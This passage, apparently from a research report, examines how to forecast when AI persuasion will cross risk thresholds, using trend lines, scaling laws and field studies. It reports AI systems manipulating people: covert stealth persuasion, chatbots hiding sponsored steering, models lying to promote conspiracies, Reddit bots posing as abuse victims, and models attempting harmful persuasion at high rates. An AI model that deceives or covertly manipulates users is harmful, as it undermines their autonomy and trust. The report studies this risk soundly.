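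With a weak setting, the experiment would need far more participants. Suppose that reasoning adds 2 points when the model uses it, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the model reasoned in every reply, about 1,600 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it reasoned in only 21.8% of replies and the effect shrank in proportion, to 0.44 points, each group would need about 33,000 people. A study of ordinary size would probably miss the effect and report that effort made no difference.

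To make a forecast, the researchers would have to run the same groups with an older model from the same company. They could then estimate how much of the rise in persuasion came from the new generation and how much from the extra reasoning.

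## How is a trend turned into a crossing date, and how far apart do the dates fall?

Suppose that a forecaster has persuasion scores for several generations of models, all tested with the same settings. The simplest forecast draws a straight line through the scores and extends it to the threshold:

crossing date = date of the latest score + (threshold − latest score) ÷ gain per month

In an invented example, the latest model shifts opinion by 12 points, new models gain 0.2 points a month and the threshold is 15 points, so the crossing is 15 months away. The forecaster has to make several choices before doing this calculation, and with persuasion scores almost any of them can move the date by years.

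### From scores to a date

The forecaster first chooses an outcome, which must be in the same unit as the threshold. An attitude shift can stay in percentage points as long as it is far from the end of the scale. Percentile gains shrink near the top, so the forecaster converts percentiles to standard deviations or Elo points.

The next choice is the predictor, the quantity on the horizontal axis. Release dates are public, but a trend over release dates combines the effects of everything that changed between models, from their size to the company's rules on political content. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is closer to a cause of progress, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. Some forecasters instead use a general capability index, which combines many test scores into one number.

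The forecaster also has to choose a curve. A straight line assumes that every month, or every tenfold increase in compute, brings the same gain. An S-shaped curve flattens as it nears a ceiling, but early scores are usually consistent with many ceilings.

The choice of which models to include matters just as much. A misuse threshold concerns the most persuasive model anyone can get, so the line should follow only the models that were more persuasive than all earlier ones. Including a small, cheap model that a company released after its best one flattens the line, even though the better model is still available.

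Forecasters often use simulation to estimate how uncertain a crossing date is. A computer randomly shifts each score within its margin of error, refits the line, records the crossing date and repeats this thousands of times. This gives a range of dates and the share of runs in which the line never reaches the threshold. The range accounts only for sampling error, not for a poorly chosen curve or changes to the test, so it is worth trying several curves and reporting all the dates.

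### OpenAI's percentiles, extended to 95%

The following example is this report's own and is only illustrative. It uses OpenAI's ChangeMyView percentiles, with a threshold of 95%, OpenAI's mark for clearly superhuman persuasion. GPT-3.5 scored 38%, and the example dates it to ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025, the example uses the 82% in Ars Technica's headline, which is within OpenAI's published range of 80 to 90%.

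The score rose 44 points in the 26 months between those dates, or 1.69 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 13 points take just under eight months, and the line reaches 95% in September 2025. On the converted scale, the rise from 38% to 82% is 1.73 standard deviations, and the rise from 82% to 95% is another 1.03. At a constant rate on this scale, the remaining rise takes almost 16 months, which moves the crossing to May 2026.

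A forecaster might consider GPT-3.5 too old to be informative and start from GPT-4o, which was released on 13 May 2024 and scored 78.1%. Another might replace o3-mini, a small model, with the full o1, which was released on 5 December 2024 and scored in the "high 80s", taken here as 88%.

| Models on the line | Scale | Line reaches 95% | If the later score were 3 points lower | If it were 3 points higher |
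|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and o3-mini | Percentage points | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 and o3-mini | Converted | May 2026 | September 2026 | January 2026 |
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | Percentage points | June 2027 | November 2037 | February 2026 |
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | Converted | Autumn 2028 | 2044 | October 2026 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Converted | August 2025 | March 2026 | March 2025 |

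*Calculated here. Three points is roughly the margin of error estimated earlier for a single ChangeMyView score.*

The central dates are more than three years apart, even though they all come from the same test. Replacing o3-mini with o1 moves the crossing from autumn 2028 to August 2025. The o1 line is the better choice for a misuse threshold, because o1 was more persuasive than o3-mini and came out earlier.

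The lines that start from GPT-4o are the least reliable because its score is so close to o3-mini's. If both scores have a margin of 3 points, a simulation on the converted scale gives an 80% chance that the crossing falls between early 2027 and 2038, and in about 3% of runs the line slopes downward and never crosses. Starting from GPT-3.5 gives a much steadier date but assumes that progress continued at the pace of 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI also revised GPT-3.5's score, and with the 50.2% it first reported, the second line in the table reaches 95% in October 2026 instead of May.

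Another problem is that the GPT-4o score comes from the September 2024 card, while the o3-mini card places GPT-4o between 80 and 90%. OpenAI had updated the model by then and may have changed the test. If GPT-4o scored exactly 80% in that later card, the line to o3-mini's 82% reaches the threshold in March 2032. If it scored more than 82%, the newer model was less persuasive and there is no crossing date.

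Three of the five central dates have already passed, but nobody can check them because OpenAI stopped publishing results from the test. The only later result to compare with the trend lines is a range of 80 to 90% for deep research, from February 2025. The line through GPT-4o and o1 gives about 91% for that month, slightly above the range. The other four lines give 82 to 84%, which is within the range, but a forecast of no progress would also have been within it.

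### Training compute instead of the calendar

The *Levers* study makes it possible to forecast attitude shift, in percentage points, from training compute. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that a model trained on ten times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would be 1.59 points more persuasive than those models, and that one trained on a hundred times the compute would be 3.19 points more persuasive.

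To turn this into a date, we need a threshold and a rate of growth. The most persuasive model in that comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinion by 11.76 points. Suppose the threshold is 20 points, so the gap is 8.24, and suppose that the compute behind the most persuasive model grows fourfold a year. Each year then brings 0.60 of a tenfold increase, since log₁₀ 4 = 0.60, and

years to the crossing = 8.24 ÷ (gain per tenfold increase × 0.60)

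The gain depends on which models the researchers include in the fit. They gave some open models identical conversational training, so size was the main difference between them. The companies' models had each received different, unpublished training.

| Models used to estimate the gain | Gain per tenfold increase in compute (95% interval) | Year of crossing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13) | 2033 (2031 to 2038) |
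| Open models with identical training | 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) | 2032 (2031 to 2034) |
| Companies' own models | 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) | 2068 (2032 to never) |

*The gains are from the study. The years are calculated here and cover only the uncertainty in the gain.*

The study's most precise estimate comes from the models that matter least for a threshold, because companies set thresholds for their own products. For those products, the study could not show that more compute makes them more persuasive. Grok 3 had an estimated twelve times the training compute of GPT-4o but was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

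OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made it 3.5 points more persuasive with no apparent change in size. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same gain would need about 160 times as much, or 3.7 years of growth at the assumed rate, so one update to an existing model can bring the crossing date forward by that long.

Unlike the percentiles, these forecasts can be compared with a later result. A forecast based on release dates would extend the line through the two versions of GPT-4o, from 8.62 points in August 2024 to 11.76 in March 2025. That line reaches 16.9 points by April 2026 and 20 points in November 2026. The compute-based forecast for April 2026 is 12.8 points, the same as Hackenburg and colleagues measured around that time in the study with professional canvassers.

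The exact match is luck, since the later study used ten issues instead of hundreds and gave every model the information prompt, which made most models more persuasive in the *Levers* study. A forecast of no change since March 2025 would also have missed by only a point. But the forecaster who drew the calendar line mistook a one-time improvement in training for a steady rate of progress and missed by about 4 points, far more than sampling error can explain.

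### Forecasting through a general capability index

Persuasion experiments with people are rare, but new models have scores on dozens of other tests within days of release. Forecasters in other fields use such scores to predict how general ability will grow, then predict the skill they care about from its relationship to general ability.

An ordinary scaling law requires researchers to train many models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about a hundred models that already existed. They found that a few underlying factors explained most of the variation in the models' benchmark scores. Within each family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, though some families turned compute into ability more efficiently than others.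 In its simplest form, with one factor, the method is

ability = *a* + *b* × log(compute)

score on a new task = S-shaped function of ability

The values of *a* and *b* differ between families, but all families share the same S-shaped function. The researchers could use the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on complex tasks.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared several versions of this approach on past data in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They then used release dates to predict each model's rating in head-to-head user votes, and used that rating to predict its success on practical tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, they forecast that by the start of 2026 models would solve 54% of problems with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress,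 recorded 65% for December 2025, according to figures quoted by Chen and colleagues. That is between the two forecasts, so the method got the general pace right, but the range was wide enough to make this a fairly easy test.

Epoch AI also publishes a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one scale with no fixed maximum. The index adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, so it can compare old and new models that never took the same test. This would solve a problem for persuasion forecasts, since researchers rarely test old and new models together.

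The hard step is predicting persuasion from general ability. If the index rises by *g* points a year and each index point adds *b* points of attitude shift, the wait in years is the remaining gap to the threshold divided by *b* × *g*. Forecasters can estimate *g* quite well, but *b* could be close to zero. If *b* is half as large as they think, the wait doubles.

Recent results give little reason to expect a large value. Between June 2024 and December 2025, the best models' accuracy rose from 54% to 93% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and from 1% to 41% on FrontierMath, which tests research-level mathematics. Over roughly the same period, average attitude shifts in AISI's studies rose from about 9 to 13 points, partly because of better prompts. Individual models don't follow the index closely either. Grok 4, for example, did very well on a test of expert knowledge but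 persuaded fewer people than its rivals. The index is still useful for predicting when small open models will catch up with today's leaders, because among small models, the larger ones clearly did better.

### Why task length is easier to extrapolate

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and tests how often models succeed at them. A model's score is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Chen and colleagues quote METR as reporting that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score in November 2025, at almost five hours.

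This measure has no upper bound, because there is always a longer task, although METR has to pay people to do the longer tasks to time them. The trend is also very large compared with the errors. Six years of doubling every seven months is about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. If METR overestimated a model's task length by 20%, a forecast based on that model would be off by about 1.8 months (log₂ 1.2 × 7 ≈ 1.8), and an error of a factor of two would move it by seven months. In the ChangeMyView example, by contrast, an error of 3 points moved one date by 16 years.

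Another advantage of task length is that an organisation can write a threshold in the same unit. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that follow the EU Code, and METR does not present its tiers as recommendations. It sets one cyberattack tier at challenges that take a typical expert 8 hours and, in the November version, another at 40 hours. The second tier is 2.3 doublings above the first, so models would reach it about 16 months later if hacking ability grew as fast as METR's general measure.

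For harmful manipulation, the August 2025 version of the template has only a blank and a note that "a measurable risk tier should be defined". A company would have to define that tier before it could estimate a crossing date.

The template also schedules quick, possibly automated tests each time the effective compute behind a model doubles. That would work badly for persuasion. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a doubling is worth 0.48 points. To find a gap of that size at twice its standard error, with the standard deviation of 20 points from Ruth's study, a company would need about 14,000 people per model. (This is a calculation made here.)

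### Did the 2024 size law hold up?

The oldest quantitative forecast of AI persuasion that we can check is the 2024 law relating persuasion to model size, which has a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages. On the curve Hackenburg and colleagues fitted, a model with 37.9 billion parameters shifts opinion by 5.77 points, and each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size adds 1.26 points.

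Extending the curve shows how large a model would have to be to reach a given threshold:

| Threshold | Parameters needed at 1.26 points per unit |
|---|---|
| 8.4 points | 300 billion |
| 12 points | 5.3 trillion |
| 20 points | 3,000 trillion |

*Calculated here from the study's estimates.*

Even the size needed for 12 points is very uncertain, ranging from about 1 trillion to 550 trillion parameters across the 95% interval for the slope. The slope also varied between issues with a standard deviation of 0.87, so it is 2.13 points per unit for an issue one standard deviation above the average and 0.39 for an issue one below. A forecaster who tested only the first kind of issue would expect progress more than five times as fast as one who tested only the second.

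The researchers also found no evidence that a more flexible curve fitted better than the plain logarithm. This supports the logarithm within the range of models they tested, but larger models could still depart from it.

The ceiling was for single messages. AI shifted opinion by more than that in the later contests with human experts, by 12.8 to 13.8 points, but those were conversations. The *Levers* study tested both formats with the same two models.

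| Model | Single message | Conversation | Added by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.2 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 3.6 |

*In percentage points. The study reports the last column and the percentage increases, from which the other two are calculated here.*

A year after the size law, messages by much newer models had effects of about 7 points, well below the ceiling and a little below the 8.4 points that the curve gives for a model of 300 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 was trained with an estimated five and a half times as much compute as GPT-4o, but its messages were no more persuasive. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the samples and issues were different, but these results don't suggest that single messages became much more persuasive.

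Conversation raised the effect by 41 to 52%. If we remove that increase from the 12.8 to 13.8 points of 2025 and 2026, the equivalent effect for a message is 8.4 to 9.8 points. Part of the remaining rise probably comes from the information prompt, which added more than 2 points in the *Levers* study, so better models need not explain much of that rise.

The size law therefore held up for single political messages, but it would have misled anyone who used it to forecast AI persuasion in general. Hackenburg and colleagues had warned that conversation might have stronger effects. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) published the work in a journal, they included the limit in the title, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. A summary from Bocconi University, where one of the researchers worked, concluded more broadly that making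 models bigger and "expecting radically more influence" may not work. So far that is right about size, but the larger gains came from changes in format, prompting and training, which a curve based on size can't predict.

The next change of format may be voice. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes OpenAI's test of the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. Spoken conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human, and its recorded clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. (The 78% is unrelated to GPT-4o's nearly identical ChangeMyView score.) If voice models have since caught up with text models, or soon do, persuasion could rise in phone calls while text scores stay flat.

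### What people have predicted

In the best-known forecast, posted on social media on 25 October 2023, OpenAI head Sam Altman predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion well before" its general intelligence surpassed that of humans. He gave no date for this and did not define superhuman persuasion or general intelligence, so readers can disagree about whether the forecast came true.

If superhuman means beating expert humans in text chat, AI was superhuman by the time of experiments that began in October 2025, two years after Altman's post. If it is measured by OpenAI's percentile, no model was superhuman when the tests stopped. The post's "well before" is also doubtful. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues described the leading models of late 2025 as increasingly superhuman in mathematics and coding, so persuasion did not obviously come first. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is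 all the AI persuasion?* that the studies support Altman's worry but that there is no sign of such power in elections or on social media. Altman was right about the direction, but his post was too vague to help anyone prepare for a particular year.

Surveys of experts have mostly measured concern rather than collecting predicted dates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one in which 2,778 AI researchers rated large-scale manipulation of public opinion among the most concerning and plausible risks of future AI. That is a reason to study the problem, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it specifies no ability level or deadline.

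Labs have been more specific about other dangers. In the deep research card of February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future". By August, according to METR's template, the developers of three models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, were treating them as possibly past such a threshold as a precaution. OpenAI's forecast came true within six months, at least in the sense that the company took this precaution. OpenAI made no such prediction about persuasion in the same card.

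OpenAI could make the biological forecast because it had several tests of one fairly concrete question, whether a novice could succeed with the model's help. OpenAI also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it was partly forecasting its own caution. The EU Code now requires signatories to estimate such dates for manipulation too, but the public summary of OpenAI's European framework contains none.

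OpenAI has declared one crossing in persuasion, and a forecast based on when AI would overtake human writers on average would have missed it. In the *GPT-4o System Card*, the company rated the model's text persuasion against thresholds it had fixed in advance and found that it had "marginally crossed into medium risk". Testers compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons.

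The decision may have been sensible, since someone who misuses a model can pick the topics where it works best. But the more comparisons a company runs, the more likely it is that a few will favour the AI, even if the model and its average performance haven't changed. To predict this kind of crossing, a forecaster would need to know how many comparisons the company plans to run and how many successes it will count as a crossing.

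A prediction market, where people bet on future events, could turn scattered opinions into a dated probability, but it needs a question that can be settled. "Will AI be superhuman at persuasion by 2028?" would lead to the same argument as Altman's post. "Will Google announce before 2028 that a model has reached its manipulation CCL?" can be settled, but bettors would mostly be guessing what Google will disclose and how it will word it. A better question would be whether, by a fixed date, a preregistered study with at least 1,000 people per group will find that text conversation shifts attitudes by an average of 20 points or more. The question would also have to specify the type of issue, the participants' starting views and the control group, since each of these can change the result by several points.

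## Would a large effect in a study mean the harm a threshold describes?

If a study found an average attitude shift of 20 points, a forecaster who had predicted when that would happen would be right, but Google could still decide that the model had not reached its manipulation CCL. The CCL also requires changed behaviour in high-stakes contexts and additional harm on a severe scale. Persuasion experiments mostly measure what people say a few minutes after a conversation that researchers paid them to have, and several more things would have to happen before anyone came to harm.

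### From a conversation to harm

| Step | In a typical experiment | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | Researchers recruit them | The persuader needs a phone number, an audience or a chatbot that people already use |
| Keeping their attention | They must finish the chat to get paid | They can ignore the message or leave |
| Changing their view | Researchers measure this within minutes | The view has to be one that matters for the harm |
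| The change lasting | Few studies check; in one, about 15% of the effect remained months later | It has to last until the vote or the payment |
| Changing what they do | A signature, or part of a £1 bonus | A vote, someone's savings, a crime |
| Doing this at scale | Nobody argues the other side | Opponents, friends and journalists answer back, perhaps with AI of their own |

Some people drop out at every step, so the share left at the end is the product of the shares who continue at each step. Suppose a campaign uses an older model to text a million voters, and later does the same with a newer model that is twice as persuasive. By then, people are tired of such texts, and only half as many are willing to talk.

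| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Voters texted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who hold a conversation | 2% | 1% |
| Share of those who change their mind | 5% | 10% |
| People who change their mind | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those who still hold the new view on election day and vote on it | 10% | 10% |
| Votes changed | 100 | 100 |

*All numbers are invented.*

A laboratory test would correctly show that persuasive ability had doubled, but the campaign would win no more votes. A forecast based on the test predicts harm only if the other shares stay the same or somebody forecasts them too.

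### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured several of these steps at once. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot used by one group argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

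Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the stealth chatbot changed support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points. A conventional experiment would have measured only the effect of the open conversation.

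We can estimate where the effect was lost. Assignment to the stealth chatbot raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If meeting it had worked as well as the open conversation, the group as a whole would have moved by 0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. Limited exposure therefore roughly halved the effect, and something else cut it by another factor of five. (This breakdown is not in the study.)

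Part of that factor is probably because the stealth argument was shorter. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. The effect may also have faded with time. Among people who'd had a conversation with an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of encountering the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the estimate for everyone. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this difference as causal, since people who talk about the economy that often may differ from the rest.

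More exposure to the argument didn't make it more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations gave the most openings for the argument encountered it 2.4 times as often as the bottom third, but their views didn't shift any further. The weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

The chatbot's restraint partly explains the weak result, but a company that made its chatbot less restrained would risk being caught. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began openly inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

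Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Other features made persuasion harder. The chatbot could bring up its case at most once per conversation, nobody had trained it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study.

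### The case that studies overstate AI's influence

Tadepalli argues that if AI could persuade as well in the world as it does in studies, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results, and that such results are missing. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, although a late swing produced by AI should have favoured the Republicans, who used it most.

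The election results are weaker evidence than they seem. The money went to ads made with AI, not to the long, responsive conversations that have large effects in experiments. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The results make an enormous effect unlikely, but they don't rule out an effect of a point or two.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative because they concern actual conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns load a chatbot with approved material and have it text voters, in some cases to change their minds. The chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. But according to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. Some people in the texting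 business think generative AI will revolutionise campaigns, but others told NPR for *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, reached a similar view from the experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though generating the words costs almost nothing, because the campaign must still pay to reach people. OpenAI's 2023 argument that AI makes persuasion nearly free left out the cost of finding an audience.

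The most specific overall judgement comes from the research organisation Forethought. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) places AI's persuasive ability between that of the median human and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat at work. AI has beaten champion debaters in experiments, but Linch's rating covers a much wider set of skills, including building relationships, capturing attention, deceiving people and starting new ideologies. A 14-minute text chat tests few of these skills.

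With moderate uncertainty, Linch gives more weight to a general impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments. That is reasonable when the data are poor, but a forecaster can't plot an impression or check a year later whether it has changed. The rating also mixes a model's ability with its effects. For example, a model that could out-argue any diplomat would have little visible effect if nobody let it negotiate.

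### Influence operations, scams and companions

Persuasive AI should do the most damage when people deliberately abuse it, and the clearest records of such abuse come from influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on these operations, from 2024, none of the five scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. Tadepalli notes that many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Russian campaign that OpenAI banned in August 2026 also seems to have reached few people.

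These reports measure the size of each operation's audience. They show that most operations reached few real readers, and contain almost no information about whether those readers changed their minds. They cover only the operations that OpenAI found, and the 2024 report predates most of the models discussed here.

Scams and companion apps are harder to judge. A victim's losses show that a fraud worked, but not that AI made it work better. Showing that would require knowing how many people the fraudsters approached, what share paid, and how a similar fraud without AI performed. The heaviest users of companion apps may be people who were already lonely or unwell, so harm among them could have begun before they used the app. Measurements that deal with these problems seem to be missing for both scams and companion apps, so the size of either effect is unknown.

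### The case that studies understate it

Ethics committees do not let researchers cheat people out of their savings or leave them with dangerous beliefs, although real manipulators do both. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) went about as far as such rules allow in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued for or against the theory and was free to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them. An experiment that allowed only honest arguments would therefore miss this ability to mislead.

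The same experiments also suggest limits on the damage. A correction afterwards reversed the increase in belief, although a real manipulator would not provide one. The increase in belief was also not enough to make participants spread the conspiracies. When they wrote mock social media posts, the models that promoted conspiracies had little effect on what they wrote, whereas the models that argued against conspiracies improved the posts a great deal.

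Linch recounts that AI accounts in the Zurich experiment on Reddit deceived users by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Linch fairly considers the unethical design more realistic for that reason. But OpenAI's 78th percentile and Zurich's 98th measure different things, so the jump between them doesn't support Linch's inference that laboratory tests fail to draw out what models can do. Weak elicitation is still a good reason to think studies underestimate what a well-funded campaign could do.

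Most studies also consist of one session with an unfamiliar AI. Velez and colleagues tested whether familiarity increases persuasion, and found that twelve weeks with the same assistant did not make stealth persuasion powerful. But a general assistant that occasionally mentions a policy is very different from a companion someone confides in every night. The experiments described so far also have not tested a coordinated campaign, in which a person hears the same claim from a chatbot, several apparent strangers and a news site.

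The strongest evidence that studies of political opinion miss something comes from a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, and others asked a chatbot for help.

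| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot openly steered reported noticing any bias. The label made no significant difference. Hiding the intent roughly halved the chatbot's advantage over the search page, to 18 points, which was still far more than the stealth chatbot achieved on basic income.

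The most likely reason for the contrast is that shoppers had asked for advice on the very decision the chatbot wanted to influence, so it could try to steer them in every conversation. The low stakes probably helped too. When shoppers were offered a dollar instead of their book, about two in three took the dollar, so many can't have cared much which book they got. Salvi and colleagues also found no significant differences among the five leading models they tested, each from a different company. If that holds, this kind of influence depends more on whether a company tells its chatbot to steer people than on the next model generation.

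### Will the model try?

A model that refuses to write propaganda can't help a propagandist, however persuasive it is. A model's willingness to persuade can change quickly between releases, and it need not follow ability. FAR.AI has tracked willingness with an automated test introduced in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). The tested model is told to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless opinions to incitement to serious crime. Another model then judges whether it tried. Because no real person is at risk, the test can cover subjects that experiments with people could not.

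| Model | Round of tests | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | August 2025 | About 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | Near 0% |
| GPT-4o | August 2025 | 60–90%, depending on the topic |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | Near 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | February 2026 | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | February 2026 | About 25% |

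*The GPT-4o range is calculated from its published refusal rates of 10 to 40%.*

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models attempted harmful persuasion far less often than their older ones. Gemini worsened with low reasoning but not with high reasoning. With low reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate was 55 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. With high reasoning, its rate was about 65 points lower than with low reasoning, which put it below the rate FAR.AI had recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates also swung sharply between earlier versions of Gemini, with no overall direction. Kowal and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google had responded to their findings by making Gemini 2.5 more than 50 points less willing to attempt harmful persuasion. That improvement was gone a few months later in Gemini 3 Pro with low reasoning.

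Extending the trend in such figures would be useless for forecasting, because a company can change its model's willingness in one round of training. A fall in willingness at two companies also protects people less than it seems to, since someone whose request Claude refuses can try another company's model. The risk of misuse depends more on the most willing of the highly persuasive models than on the average willingness across models.

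Models' use of manipulative cues and their effectiveness may also rise together. Google saw no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's more frequent manipulative cues made it more effective. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* points out that in Google's results the average odds of belief change roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. FAR.AI considers a real increase the most likely explanation, though the error bars are too wide to establish one.

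### The step that most limits a forecast of harm

For political persuasion, the weakest step is getting people to hold a full conversation about the subject. A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply, as in the midterm campaign that Tadepalli describes. Assume, generously, that every reply leads to a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, which moved support by 21 points, and that 15% of the effect survives until election day:

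1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.21 × 0.15 ≈ 540 votes

The effect of a conversation could grow at most about fivefold, from 21 points to 100, and the share of it that lasts could grow less than sevenfold. The reply rate could in principle grow almost sixtyfold, so it could change the result far more than the other two. Persuasion tests also provide the least information about the reply rate, because researchers pay everyone to take part.

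A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the audience. If the stealth chatbot's 1-point effect were real, it would change 10,000 votes per million users, many more than the texting campaign, although it would move each person far less. But people seldom talk to chatbots about voting. In one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting, and about 0.01% contained a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. If more people start asking chatbots how to vote, the political case will come to resemble the bookshop, and harm could rise sharply even if the models don't improve.

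The most useful data would therefore be about engagement, and some would be cheap to collect. A campaign could randomly assign voters to receive texts from an older model, a newer model, a human volunteer or no texts at all, and record who replies and how long they stay. With about 6,100 voters per group, the difference between reply rates of 1.7% and 2.2% would be twice its standard error. Measuring the effect on the opinions of everyone contacted would be much harder. If 1.7% reply and their opinions move by 21 points, the average across the whole group is 0.36 points, and detecting that would take about 157,000 survey answers per group. Both sample sizes are this report's calculations. Researchers would do better to measure engagement in the field and persuasion in experiments, then check the combined estimate with an occasional very large trial.

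Chatbot companies could help measure the audience for AI persuasion by publishing, every few months, how often users ask for advice on votes, investments and medical treatment. For fraud, the equivalent figure is the share of people scammers approach who pay, with and without AI. Forecasters could use these figures to see whether the audience is growing along with persuasive ability.
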